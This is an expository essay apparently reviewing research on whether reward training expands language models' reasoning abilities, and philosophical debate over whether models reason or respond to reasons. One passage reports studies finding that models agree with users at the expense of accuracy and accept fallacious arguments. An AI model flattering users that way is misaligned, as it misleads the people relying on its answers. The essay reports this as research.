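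With *k* set to 256, pass@*k* counts a problem as solved even if 255 of the answers are wrong. This works for finding the limits of what a model can do, but it is less useful to someone with a new question, who would have to find the correct answer among the others.

### When the base model overtakes

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared how well models did on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures before and after reward training. The models had between 7 and 32 billion weights. Most came from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family. The mathematics tests ranged from primary-school word problems to the AIME, a hard American competition for high school students.

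The trained models did better with one try on every test, but the base models overtook them as the number of tries rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, the largest base model was about 9% ahead at 128 tries. Models trained with stronger methods started nearly 30% ahead of their base models on the AIME but eventually lost their lead too. Each base model could solve nearly all the AIME problems that its trained version could solve.

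Lucky guesses could explain some of this. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing blindly 1,024 times would get a given problem right with a probability of about 64%. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the problems that each model rarely solved. On the AIME, the base model had solved seven of these, and leaving out one unclear case, five of the other six had at least one sound trace. On the primary-school problems, it was 24 of 25. These are small samples, but programming supports them, since a guess is very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests and the base models overtook there too. (For programming and pictures, the starting models had already had some post-training.)

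Yue and colleagues also followed one model during training. Its first-try success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 fell. Training tends to make a model's answers less varied, which could explain the fall. But when the researchers made a trained model's sampling more random, to match its base model's variety, it still did worse than the base model over many tries.

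They conclude that the trained models' reasoning abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model". The evidence that these models gained reliability and lost some range is strong. The claim that their abilities originate from the base model is less secure, because it rests partly on a measurement of how likely the base model was to write the trained model's answers to only two AIME problems.

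Distillation gave a different result. A model trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, solved considerably more problems than its base model, however many tries each had.

### A few tokens at the forks

Researchers can also compare a base model and its trained version one token at a time. Akgül and colleagues had three base models write solutions and checked which token a trained version would have chosen at each position. This made four pairs, since one base model had two trained versions. At only 1% to 4% of positions, the trained model's choice differed from the base model's but was still among the base model's top five. On average, that choice ranked second for the base model. The paper's text reports no cases where the trained model's choice fell outside the top five, but its table puts these at 0.01% to 0.12% of positions.

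The disagreements clustered where the base model was uncertain how to continue. Akgül and colleagues then let each base model write again, but inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed. This reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly, which was almost guaranteed because both models always chose their most likely token, so the result was nearly the text the trained model would have written alone. The informative finding is that it took so few insertions. Random substitutions at these positions didn't help.

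Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, ran a similar experiment in both directions with a limited number of swaps. A 32-billion-weight base model solved 8% of one year's AIME problems. Inserting an average of 38 tokens per answer from a reward-trained version raised this to 25%, the trained version's level. Putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into each of the trained version's answers lowered its score to 8%. A more strongly trained version scored 44%, and matching it took about 280 tokens per answer, or 8% of the text. That version also sometimes overrode choices the base model had been confident about. Training by imitation changed many more positions than either kind of reward training.

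Akgül and colleagues conclude that reward training selects among existing options and doesn't teach new capabilities. They devised a cheaper method to show that full reinforcement learning is unnecessary. The base model makes 20 attempts at each of 50 problems that it sometimes solves. They then train a small add-on to favour the tokens chosen at uncertain points in correct attempts and avoid those chosen in incorrect ones. For one 7-billion-weight model, this cost about $5 and raised the average score on six tests from 35% to 47%. Two versions trained with full reinforcement learning, at an estimated $600 and $6,300, scored 41% and 48.5%.

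Akgül and colleagues call their method free of reinforcement learning, but it still checks answers and makes tokens more or less likely according to the result, though only in a single round. A smaller model improved about half as much when it learned only from its correct attempts as when it also learned from its failures. The experiment shows that a modest gain in mathematics doesn't need an expensive training run, but it leaves open whether a long run could achieve more.

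Small changes to token choices can also add up to a solution that the base model would almost never produce. Suppose a solution depends on ten forks, and at each one the base model picks the right token 30% of the time. It gets through all ten about once in 170,000 tries (0.3¹⁰). If training raises the chance at each fork to 95%, the model gets through 60% of the time. The base model could already make each of the right choices, but a thousand samples from it would probably not include the whole solution.

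### Knowing how and knowing when

A model that can carry out a step may still fail to use it at the right moment, like a student who could check an answer of 10 cents but doesn't. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward training mainly teaches models when to use such steps. They intervened in activations, the numbers that a network computes internally as it processes text. Adding a suitable set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations can push a model towards some behaviour. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) had made models switch approaches more often by adding such a vector, and less often by subtracting it.

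The new experiment combined two models.

1. The researchers collected sentences from a trained model's reasoning traces. A small network sorted them, by their activations, into between 5 and 15 categories of reasoning step, such as checking an intermediate result.
2. For each category, they searched for a steering vector that would move the base model towards the trained model's next token at places where the two disagreed.
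3. The base model then solved new problems while the trained model processed the same text. Wherever they disagreed, the program identified the category of step from the trained model's activations and added the matching vector to the base model.

The base model still had to produce every token. The measure of success was the share of the gap that steering closed:

share recovered = (steered score − base score) / (trained score − base score).

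Four pairs of models in which the trained model had learned by reward alone recovered about 76% on average across three sets of mathematics problems. The paper reports an average of 11% for models trained on a teacher's traces, but this matches the published scores only if it includes a model trained first on traces and then by reward. The four models trained on traces alone average about 8.5%.

Venhoff and colleagues argue that this difference must come from the steering vectors, because the two kinds of trained model score about equally well. But at 1.5 billion weights, the reward-trained model solved 59% of one set of competition problems and the distilled one 93%, and the two had started from different base models. The 32-billion-weight models allow a fairer comparison, since both started from the same base model and ended with similar scores.

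| Problems | How the model was trained | Base | Steered base | Trained | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary-school word problems | Reward | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| | Teacher's traces | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
| Competition problems | Reward | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| | Teacher's traces | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

The difference is still large, which supports the main conclusion. For the reward-trained models, steering was applied to only about 5% to 12% of tokens. In tests on two of these pairs, choosing the category at random cut the recovered share from about 77% to 20–28%. Using random vectors made the models perform worse than no steering.

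The title is still a little too strong. The researchers relied on the trained model throughout to determine where to steer and which category to use, and they used its tokens to find the vectors and set the strength of each one. A vector that works shows that the base model can produce a kind of step when steered the right way, but not that it would ever arrange those steps into a solution by itself. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low recovery for distilled models could also mean that their search missed vectors that exist.

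### Longer training and new shortcuts

Yue and colleagues studied models that other groups had mostly trained for a fairly short time, and left open whether more training would change the result. In a 2025 paper, *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve some problems that its starting model couldn't solve even with extensive sampling. Lifan Yuan and colleagues reported the same year that models could learn through reward to apply one string operation to the output of another.

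It is hard to tell whether a reasoning method is new to a model trained on a vast amount of text. Something similar may have appeared in the text, or the base model may use the method so rarely that nobody has seen it. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by training a small transformer from scratch in an artificial world where they knew every rule.

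In this world, a letter can expand into a string of letters, and the string can contract back. Suppose *a* can expand into *qs*, *q* into *nd*, and *s* into *iq*. Then a model can reduce *ndiq* to *a* in three steps: *ndiq* to *qiq*, *qiq* to *qs*, and *qs* to *a*. During pretraining, the model was trained only on chains of single steps, chosen at random. Abdulsalam and colleagues then gave it strings to reduce and rewarded it only for finishing with the correct letter.

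The model had room for 256 tokens, enough for a level 1 solution written in single steps. At level 2, such a solution is one step too long, and each further level adds another step, so the harder levels need shortcuts. One kind of shortcut, a macro, combines successive steps, such as going straight from *qiq* to *a*. Another does two independent steps at once, such as going from *ndiq* to *qs*. Because the researchers knew the rules, a program could check whether each shortcut was valid.

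With 1,024 tries per problem, the base model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems.

| Level | Solved by the base model within 1,024 tries |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% |
| 2 | 18.75% |
| 3 | 6.25% |
| 4 | 0% |
| 5 | 0% |

After reward training on levels 1 to 3, the model could solve problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 tries. At first, training mainly strengthened single steps, and the shortcuts appeared later. Macros began to increase after about 5,000 rounds and overtook single steps by about 12,500. The shortcuts that do two things at once came later still. By the end, most of the macros in the model's answers were ones it had used earlier in training, so it was drawing on a stock of methods it had built up rather than finding each one by luck.

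A comparison model learned by imitating its own successful attempts. It improved faster at first and then stopped improving. It also tried many shortcuts, but most were invalid. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain this with a simple calculation. If *n* of *G* attempts at a problem succeed, and a shortcut appears in *k*⁺ of the successes and *k*⁻ of the failures, then GRPO makes the shortcut more common or less common depending on the sign of

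*k*⁺/*n* − *k*⁻/(*G* − *n*).

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and four failures. The share of successes containing the shortcut minus the share of failures containing it is 1/2 − 4/6, which is negative, so GRPO discourages the shortcut. A model trained only to imitate its successes would copy the shortcut too.

The macros also depended on pretraining. They emerged reliably only if the base model had seen contractions following one another in chains. Seeing about as many contractions scattered among expansions wasn't enough. So reward training built on steps and short sequences of steps that were already in the base model.

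The length limit makes the result less dramatic than the zeros suggest, because the base model might have solved some of the hard problems in single steps with a higher limit. The training gave the model a more compact procedure, but it may not have let it solve problems that no number of single steps could solve. Similarly, people who learn to multiply by 25 by dividing by 4 and multiplying by 100 gain a new method, even though they could already do the multiplication the long way.

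Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an existing language model with 4 billion weights. The model had to simplify circuits of logic gates, again with too little room to do it one gate at a time. They hid the gates' usual names and first trained the model to remove single gates. Even with 1,024 tries, this version rarely solved circuits that were too long for that method. After reward training, they tested the model on 40 circuits at each of four increasing levels of difficulty. It solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them, respectively, with only 16 tries per circuit, and every solution used valid shortcuts.

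The shortcuts weren't just memorised strings, since the variable names changed from problem to problem. The model also correctly applied one shortcut that training had neither demonstrated nor required, on seven of the nine circuits where it would help. This shortcut reduces "X, or exactly one of Y and Y" to X, because "exactly one of Y and Y" is always false. But the model never used a rule with a different structure, which reduces "X and Y, or X" to X, on any of the 11 circuits where it applied.

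This is the best evidence so far that rewarding final answers can produce valid procedures that a model didn't use in practice before. It is weaker evidence about the original Qwen3-4B, because the comparison was with a version that had just learned to work one gate at a time. The original's training data probably included these simplifications under their ordinary names, and learning to work gate by gate may have made the model less likely to skip steps.

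### Parts and wholes

In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) found that even when a model already has the parts of a method, training it on those parts usually isn't enough to give it the whole. They used operations on data structures, the forms in which programs store information. A simple task might ask the model to insert one number into a list, and a compound task might ask for an insertion, a deletion and another insertion in turn.

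One copy of each model received rewards on simple tasks and another on compound tasks, for the same number of training steps. Training on simple tasks often improved performance on those tasks but did little for compound ones, while training on compound tasks improved performance on both. This pattern held for three models with 4 to 8 billion weights, and in a small test on requests that required calling other software.

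Part of the explanation is that errors accumulate over a long task. But He and colleagues also note that a compound task puts the model in situations that single steps rarely create, such as continuing from a list it has just changed. The difference was largest when a task split into branches whose results the model had to combine later. Models trained on single steps did the individual steps of these tasks almost perfectly, but got almost none of the longer compound tasks right.

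This fits the experiment with letters, where the model learned single steps in pretraining and was then rewarded on whole problems. In both studies, models had to learn to put steps together. People learn in a similar way, since a lesson about one kind of reasoning problem often doesn't help with another. Training on compound tasks gave only modest gains on tasks that needed unfamiliar skills. He and colleagues also didn't sample the base models hundreds of times, so their results don't show whether those models could already produce correct compound solutions at a low rate.

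### What a latent ability is

Many of these studies ask whether an ability was latent, meaning present in the base model before training brought it out. But a language model gives almost any text some probability. Yue and colleagues note that even picking tokens at random would produce a correct solution, given an astronomically large number of tries. If any probability above zero counts as having an ability, every model can prove every theorem with a short enough proof, and training could never add a new ability.

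A claim about latent ability therefore needs to state how many tries the model gets. If each try has a small probability *p* of success, the model needs about 0.69/*p* tries for an even chance of at least one success. A solution with a 1% chance takes about 69 tries, which requires little compute. The solution with ten forks takes about 117,000, which may be worth running for an important theorem but not for a homework question. There is no natural cutoff between these numbers beyond which the model lacks the ability, so researchers have to choose one and report it.

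Conditions other than the budget also affect whether a solution appears. Worked examples in the prompt can make a solution much more likely, and Yue and colleagues deliberately left them out. They also sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability at each step. A solution that needed a token outside that group at any step could never appear, even though the model had given it some probability. A length limit can also make an otherwise workable method useless, as it did in the letter experiment.

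Repeated failures are also hard to interpret, because they can show that a model rarely solves a problem but not that it can't. If a model fails at a problem 1,024 times in a row, its chance of solving it on each try could still be as high as 0.3%, since a model with that chance would fail that many times in a row about 5% of the time.

Some researchers look for latent ability inside the network instead. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the correct answer from a model's activations before it wrote anything. On the hardest version of one logic task, with several options to choose from, a probe on a base model was right 89% of the time, compared with 35% for a probe on a network with random weights. Post-training usually raised the probes' accuracy by less than five percentage points, while it raised the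 accuracy of the models' written answers by 11 to 54 points.

A probe's score isn't directly comparable with success in writing a solution, because the probe has labelled examples to learn from and a short list of options to choose from. Zhang and colleagues also found that whether a written answer was correct had little to do with what the probe could read at the start. It depended much more on the activations at the end, which depended mainly on the content of the reasoning in between. So the models were mostly constructing their answers as they wrote, rather than writing down answers they had already worked out.

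A base model can therefore have an ability in one of these senses and lack it in another. For example, it may rank the right token among the most likely at every decision point, yet almost never produce the whole solution. It may also take the right steps when steered but never without steering. In the terms used for people, reward training mostly changed habits in the studies by Yue, Akgül and Venhoff, but it changed procedures in the letter experiment.

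### Which results conflict

Yue and colleagues and *ProRL* disagree about whether reward training extends what a model can solve over many tries. But they studied different models and lengths of training, so both could be right about the models they tested. The letter experiment is a clear counterexample to the general claim that reward training only reweights complete solutions that the base model would produce in a reasonable number of tries.

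Akgül and colleagues' measurements are consistent with that experiment, although their conclusion also seems to conflict with it. They compared choices at single positions, while Abdulsalam and colleagues compared whole solutions. A new procedure could result from changing a few choices to ones the base model had ranked second.

The studies agree most closely about distillation. A model trained on a teacher's traces solved more problems over many tries, and steering could recover little of the gain. In Alibaba's experiment, imitation training also changed more of the model's tokens. This is unsurprising, since the traces come from another model and may contain steps the student would never have taken. Distillation seems to change different things in a model than training with a checker does.

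### From small open models to the largest systems

The models in these experiments had at most 32 billion weights, and most had fewer than 10 billion. Many came from Alibaba's Qwen family, so some results could reflect how Alibaba prepared its base models. Nearly all the tests were in mathematics, programming or logic, where a program can check the answer. Leading AI companies train much larger models, often with more reinforcement learning and on tasks where the model uses tools over many steps.

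Some evidence suggests that stronger training has effects that are harder to explain as a change of emphasis. In Alibaba's experiment, matching the more strongly trained model took about seven times as many tokens per answer. In Venhoff and colleagues' experiment, steering recovered 83% or more of the gap on competition problems for the two smallest reward-trained models, but only 49% to 60% for the two largest. The largest model also had the widest gap, so this isn't a clean comparison of sizes. Still, the 76% average may not apply to a model with a hundred times as much training.

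AI systems have also proved theorems that nobody had proved before, so those proofs can't have been in the training text. That doesn't settle whether reward training made the proofs possible, because the base model might already have had a tiny probability of producing them. To find out, a developer would have to give the base model the same problems, tools and number of tries. Outside researchers usually can't do this for the leading closed models, because the companies don't release the base versions.

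## Whether reasons can change how a language model reasons

Reward training changes a model's reasoning without giving it reasons, since the checker only scores answers. Chatbot users do give models reasons. If a model answers that the ball costs 10 cents, a user can point out that the total would then be $1.20, and the model will often correct itself. This looks like persuasion, but some philosophers deny that it is, and some deny that language models think at all.

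### The argument from rationality

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue that thinkers are rational by nature and that ChatGPT wouldn't be. Gottlieb and colleagues restate the argument for language models in general:

1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.
3. So language models do not think.

The argument is valid because its premises would require a thinking model to be both rational and not rational. "Rational" here means making correct inferences in most cases, and an inference is correct if its premises entail or support its conclusion.

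As Gottlieb and colleagues describe it, the argument for the second premise is that all of a model's evidence would be about words. For example, it might learn in training that "Armstrong" usually follows "the first person to walk on the moon was". If it concluded something about the moon from this, it would be confusing words with what they stand for. If it drew conclusions only about words, its inferences could be correct, but it would be thinking only about text.

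This is too hasty, because facts about words can be good evidence about the world. People mostly write "Armstrong" there because Armstrong was the first, and historians rely on documents in a similar way. Millière and Buckner also warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, which is to assume that if a model was trained to predict tokens, then predicting tokens is all it does. They describe a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the board position from the network's activations. When they altered the activations to flip a piece, the network chose a move that was legal on the altered board. So training on text can produce internal states that track what the text is about, at least in a simple game. Whether a chatbot's states track the real world is more controversial.

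Stoljar and Zhang don't present the first premise as a necessary truth, and they allow for ordinary human errors. They ask readers to imagine a thinker that never responds correctly to its evidence, and say it would be better to assume that it isn't a thinker. The argument from interpretation similarly supported a minimum level of rationality. But the example suggests only that a thinker must get some inferences right, while the premise is that a thinker gets most of them right. A system that got a third of its inferences right would meet the first condition but not the second.

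Gottlieb and colleagues reply that anything irrational must be thinking. An irrational system makes incorrect inferences, incorrect inferences are still inferences, and inferring is a kind of thinking. A maths teacher who finds a bad step in a pupil's work doesn't conclude that the pupil made no inference. The argument is convincing for individual mistakes but less so for a system that never infers correctly. If every move someone made broke the rules of chess, it would be odd to say they were playing chess badly. But language models do make some correct inferences. Millière and Buckner note that the models increasingly solve competition problems that require valid step-by-step proofs.

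Gottlieb and colleagues favour a third possibility, that a model might think without being either rational or irrational. For example, when the word "unscrupulous" makes someone think of lawyers, the person is thinking, but the step is an association, so it isn't a correct or incorrect inference.

### Four ways to change a model

Gottlieb and colleagues support this possibility with the modifiability test, which they apply to people's associations and inferences as well:

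1. If a transition between thoughts can be directly changed only by extinction or counterconditioning, and not by rational intervention, it is probably associative.
2. A language model's transitions can be directly changed only by extinction or counterconditioning.
3. So if a language model has thoughts, the transitions between them are probably associative.

They defend the second premise by going through what people can do to a model that already exists.

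| Means of change | Example | How Gottlieb and colleagues classify it |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining | A model trained only on "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" gets further training on Wikipedia, where "furiously" rarely follows "sleep", and switches to "peacefully" | Extinction |
| Fine-tuning on human ratings | People give low ratings to "that's a stupid question", and the model stops producing it | Counterconditioning |
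| Sampling settings | A higher temperature makes answers to "Where is Paris?" more varied | Not a direct change |
| Conversation | A user tells a model that Baltimore is not in Texas | Not a rational intervention |

Temperature controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. A model gives each possible next token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and at temperature *T* it picks that token with a probability proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*). Suppose that at a temperature of 1 it answers "France" 90% of the time and "Europe" 10% of the time. At a temperature of 2, it answers "France" 75% of the time and "Europe" 25%. Near 0, it always answers "France". The setting affects every choice in the same way, whether or not it concerns Paris. Gottlieb and colleagues compare it to electrodes that make someone think of food whenever they try to solve an equation. The comparison seems right, since electrodes could disrupt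 an inference as easily as an association, and their effect wouldn't reveal which one the person had been making.

Conversation is the hardest case for them. If a prompt says that 1 gives 3, 2 gives 5 and 3 gives 7, a model can work out that 4 gives 9. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this looks like learning and doesn't look much like association, especially if the model is using the rule *y* = 2*x* + 1. They deny that it is a rational intervention because of what it takes to act for a reason. Health is a reason to eat vegetables, but someone might eat them only to please their parents. A rational intervention has to supply a motivating reason, meaning the one that actually guides the thinker. Philosophers disagree about whether motivating reasons are beliefs, propositions or facts, but on all of these views the thinker has to believe something. The argument then runs as follows:

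1. A consideration can be a thinker's motivating reason only if the thinker believes it.
2. A model's beliefs, if it has any, depend on its weights.
3. Conversation doesn't change the weights.
4. So nothing a user tells a model can become its motivating reason.

People can direct their attention rationally or irrationally. In an example from the philosopher Susanna Siegel, an employer irrationally focuses on certain details in a CV because of a conclusion inferred from a prejudice. On Siegel's account, attention is open to rational criticism only when the conclusion of an inference controls it. Someone might argue that conversation works by directing a model's attention, but as Gottlieb and colleagues point out, researchers would have to know that models make inferences before they could use attention as evidence that they do.

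### Beliefs that last for one conversation

The weakest step is the claim that a model's beliefs depend only on its weights. One objection, not taken from a published reply, is that a model might also hold beliefs in its activations, which change with every prompt. The Othello network's record of the board must be in its activations, because its weights are the same in every game. When researchers changed that record, the network's moves changed to match.

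Gottlieb and colleagues place beliefs in the weights because they take beliefs to be standing states, which persist when not in use. But they also count passing judgements as thoughts, and a passing judgement can guide what someone does. A driver who hears that a bridge is closed will take another road, even if they have forgotten about the bridge by evening. A person with severe amnesia can follow an argument, change their mind because of it, and remember none of it an hour later. In both cases the person had a motivating reason, even if they later forgot it.

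It is still uncertain whether anything in a model's activations should be called a belief. Millière and Buckner describe Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein's proposal that a belief-like state should track the truth, be consistent with the model's other such states, be readable in the same way across topics, and guide what the model writes. Current methods haven't found states that meet this standard. Probes that had learned to tell true statements from false ones did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. This is a reason to doubt that researchers can yet identify a model's beliefs anywhere, and it doesn't justify looking for them only in the weights.

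Frozen weights may not even be evidence that a model doesn't make inferences. A reason usually changes an inference by changing a premise rather than a rule, as with the red bananas. If a model's rules are in its weights and some of its premises are in the prompt, a new premise in the prompt should change its conclusions without changing its weights. Similarly, a program that derives theorems from axioms will derive new theorems when given a new axiom, without being altered.

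A model that corrects itself may only be continuing a familiar kind of text, in which an apology follows a complaint. Researchers can test this by varying the quality of the objections. A model that responds to reasons should give up a wrong answer when a user makes a good objection and keep a right answer when the objection is bad. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, describe findings that models tend to agree with their users at the expense of accuracy, and that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often accepted fallacious arguments unless a prompt asked for criticism. These findings suggest that some apparent persuasion is just agreement. But those models are now old, and a model can accept some bad arguments and still respond to good ones, as people do.

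### Whether training is conditioning

Another objection, which has no published source, is that persuasion also changes the brain. When people accept an argument and remember it, some connections between their brain cells change, and nobody concludes from this that the argument conditioned them. So the fact that training adjusts connections doesn't show that it is conditioning. Gottlieb and colleagues would agree, since they say that associationism about the underlying machinery is trivially true of any neural network. Their claim is about the mental processes that run on that machinery, so they have to support it with the likeness between training and conditioning.

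Training a language model resembles conditioning in that it works gradually, through repetition. The same procedure will make a model more likely to produce sound proofs or nonsense, depending on the examples, whereas persuasion is supposed to depend on whether the reason is any good. This is a strong argument that training isn't persuasion, but it doesn't establish that the result of training is an association. Children learn arithmetic and reading largely by drill, and can end up following rules. If later training can remove a rule from a network as easily as it removes a link between "sleep" and "furiously", then the modifiability test, which classifies a step in reasoning by how it can be changed, will count both as associations. The test is therefore only indirect evidence about what kind of step it is.

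Gottlieb and colleagues accept that the line between association and inference isn't perfectly sharp and that associative learning includes more than these two methods. They think their argument holds as long as every direct way to change a model is one of the two.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) object to a related style of argument in *Deflating Deflationism*. People who study a list containing "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream" often remember seeing "sleep", which wasn't on it. This suggests that association affects memory, but it doesn't show that people can't reason in other ways. Grzankowski and colleagues make the same point about language models that state plausible falsehoods. It also applies to the claim that models have purely associative minds, because even good evidence of some associations doesn't rule out other processes.

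Conditioning also has trouble explaining how models transfer what they learn to new cases (again, this objection isn't from a published reply). Associations can spread by resemblance, as when a dog that has learned to salivate at one bell also salivates at a similar one. But after reward training, models applied shortcuts to logic circuits whose variables had different names, and which resembled the old circuits mainly in their logical form. A defender of association could say that the models associate forms, but an association that responds to form and ignores content is hard to distinguish from a rule. Behaviour alone may not settle the question, so some researchers have looked inside networks.

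### A network that tracks variables

The best-understood example is the variable-tracking network that Millière and Buckner discuss. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small transformer on short programs. A program might contain the lines *b* = 8, *q* = *b* and *z* = *q*, mixed with irrelevant lines, and end with a query for the value of *z*. To answer 8, the network has to follow the chain from *z* to *q* to *b*. The chains had one to four steps.

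The network learned in three phases. At first it learned only that the answer should be a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time, close to chance. Then it learned the shortcut of giving the number in the first line, or sometimes the second. This raised its accuracy to 56%, because the programs Wu and colleagues generated tended to have the right number near the top. Finally its accuracy rose above 99.9% on programs it hadn't trained on, wherever the answer was.

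To find out how the network did this, Wu and colleagues ran it on pairs of programs that differed in one number, such as the 8 in *b* = 8. They copied activations from one run into the other at one place in the network and checked whether the answer changed. This let them trace the number from line to line along the chain. They also found that the network stored numbers and variable names in separate parts of its activations. Swapping only the numbers changed the answer as expected 92% of the time, and swapping only the names did so 87% of the time.

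This is strong evidence of a procedure that works the same way whatever the letters and digits are. But the network also kept its first shortcut. When the answer was in the first line, it still sent that number almost directly to the end, and it used the general procedure only when the shortcut would fail. A correct answer from this network is therefore weak evidence about which method produced it.

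The experiment weakens one of Gottlieb and colleagues' supporting points. They cite research suggesting that transformers don't bind variables to values, which would be a sign that models lack thoughts with sentence-like parts. Wu and colleagues' network does bind variables, although it wasn't designed to. The network is small and was trained on one task, so it doesn't show that chatbots bind variables too. There is some evidence about ordinary language models, however. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found that sufficiently large models in two families attach a kind of label to a thing and its attributes to record which belong together. The labels worked across different tasks.

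### A circuit for syllogisms

In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) studied GPT-2 Medium, a language model with 345 million weights that was trained on ordinary text. They gave it unfinished arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The model succeeded if it gave C a higher probability than B.

Kim and colleagues found a circuit, meaning a small part of the network that does most of the computation for a task. Given "all A are B, all B are C, therefore all A are", early layers wrongly favour B, because it followed "all A are" the first time. Other components detect that B appears in both premises, and a later one suppresses it. The remaining components carry C to the end of the text, where it becomes the model's answer. When the researchers disabled the circuit, performance fell, and when they disabled everything they had identified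 as outside it, performance recovered completely.

The circuit also mattered when words replaced the letters, but it wasn't always enough. On its own, it did fairly well on arguments with true premises, such as "All men are humans. All humans are mortal." But it couldn't restore normal performance when a premise was false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond." Changing the first term, which shouldn't affect the answer, made almost no difference on average with letters but a clear difference with words. Kim and colleagues conclude that knowledge about the world interferes with the circuit. Millière and Buckner similarly describe the circuit as general but say that conflicting knowledge can override it.

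It is less clear that the circuit follows a rule of logic. Kim and colleagues describe it as a form of error correction and deny that it uses abstract logical principles. A mechanism that suppresses repeated terms might also favour C after "All A are B. All C are B", even though it doesn't follow that all A are C. The model also did badly on other valid forms of syllogism, reaching 60% accuracy on only four of the fifteen tested and scoring 4% on the worst. Some newer small models are much better at completing the original form. One with 1.5 billion weights was right 100% of the time with letters, 99% with true premises and 90% with false ones. So the amount of interference from world knowledge may vary widely between models.

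### When a learned rule becomes built in

The variable-tracking network may have a built-in rule in Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's sense, depending on how strictly one reads their conditions. Millière and Buckner say that the network's internal states would need sentence-like parts and its procedure would need to be as robust as a logical rule. The network stores names and numbers separately, which is some evidence of parts. Its procedure also resembles a logical rule that appears in Carroll's dialogue with the Tortoise, that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other. The evidence of robustness is weaker, because the chains were short and the network often used its shortcut instead.

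If a model acquired a rule such as modus ponens through training, the rule would be both learned and built in, and whether it counted as fixed would depend on how someone tried to change it. A user could argue in a conversation that modus ponens is invalid, and the model might agree and write an essay against it. It might still use modus ponens throughout the essay, like the logician who rejects the rule but can't stop following it. Its developers could weaken the rule without an argument, by training the model further.

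Conversation may still change more than a model's conclusions. A prompt can describe a new procedure, and a model that can already apply general instructions to particular cases may carry it out step by step, much as Carrie learned to use "or". The adoption problem suggests that no prompt could give a model that ability if it lacked it, though training might. The procedure lasts only for that conversation unless someone saves the text for later ones or uses it as training data. So reasons can plausibly change a model's premises and some of its procedures for a while, if the model responds to the quality of those reasons. Only training seems able to change the rules it uses to apply those premises and procedures.

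### Simulated, apparent and statistical reasoning

Other writers avoid the question of built-in rules and disagree about what to call a model's behaviour. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, argue that reasoning can be purely behavioural. They say a model that imitates how people think through a problem can test an approach, notice a mistake and reach a new answer, and they count this as reasoning. They compare it to how children learn to reason by copying others before they understand the principles. They concede that this kind of reasoning is brittle, because models lack common sense and contact with the world, and one wrong step can ruin all the steps after it.

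The steps a model writes sometimes don't seem to matter, which is a problem for the view that imitating such steps is what makes this reasoning. Millière and Buckner report that models can do better after training on reasoning traces that are invalid or even nonsensical. Kempt and Lavie themselves mention an experiment in which meaningless filler tokens worked as well as written reasoning. On such tasks, the extra text may just give the network more room to compute. But Zhang and colleagues found that the content of a trace affected the answer on their logic tasks, so the importance of the steps probably varies by task. We also can't use a purely behavioural definition to tell whether a user's argument worked as a reason or as a cue, since the visible result may be the same.

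Floridi and colleagues defend nearly the opposite view. They focus on abduction, or reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. Asked why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model may suggest a weak battery or thick engine oil and then pick the battery as more likely, as a mechanic might. Floridi and colleagues argue that the model hasn't compared any hypotheses or checked them against the world. In their view, it has learned which words tend to appear in such explanations, so it has a "stochastic" core and only appears to perform abduction. They accept that the words carry a great deal of knowledge about causes, and that a model can suggest hypotheses worth investigating.

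They attribute impressive test results to the number of similar examples in the training text, and they expect models to fail when a puzzle takes an unfamiliar form. This view fits many failures of older models, but it fits less well with the theorems that AI systems were the first to prove. The contrast between core and appearance is also doubtful. A model's last step is to choose a token from a set of probabilities, but the computation that produces those probabilities may follow a rule. The variable-tracking network, for example, assigns a probability to every token, and it gives 8 a high probability because it has followed the chain from *z* to *b*.

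Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, goes further and proposes to stop using the word "reasoning" for language models. In its place, Højer would use "inference" in the statistician's sense of generalising or predicting from data. A language model is a function, written κ, that takes a text *x* and gives a probability for each possible next token. If a rule such as modus ponens leads from *x* to *y*, then the model respects the rule to the extent that

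κ(*y* | *x*) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is a small number. If a model gives the right conclusion a probability of at least 98%, for example, δ is 0.02. The probabilities should also stay about the same when someone rewords *x* without changing its logic. For Højer, any logic in a model's output consists of regularities like these, which it has picked up from its training text. Nothing in the design or the training goal guarantees them.

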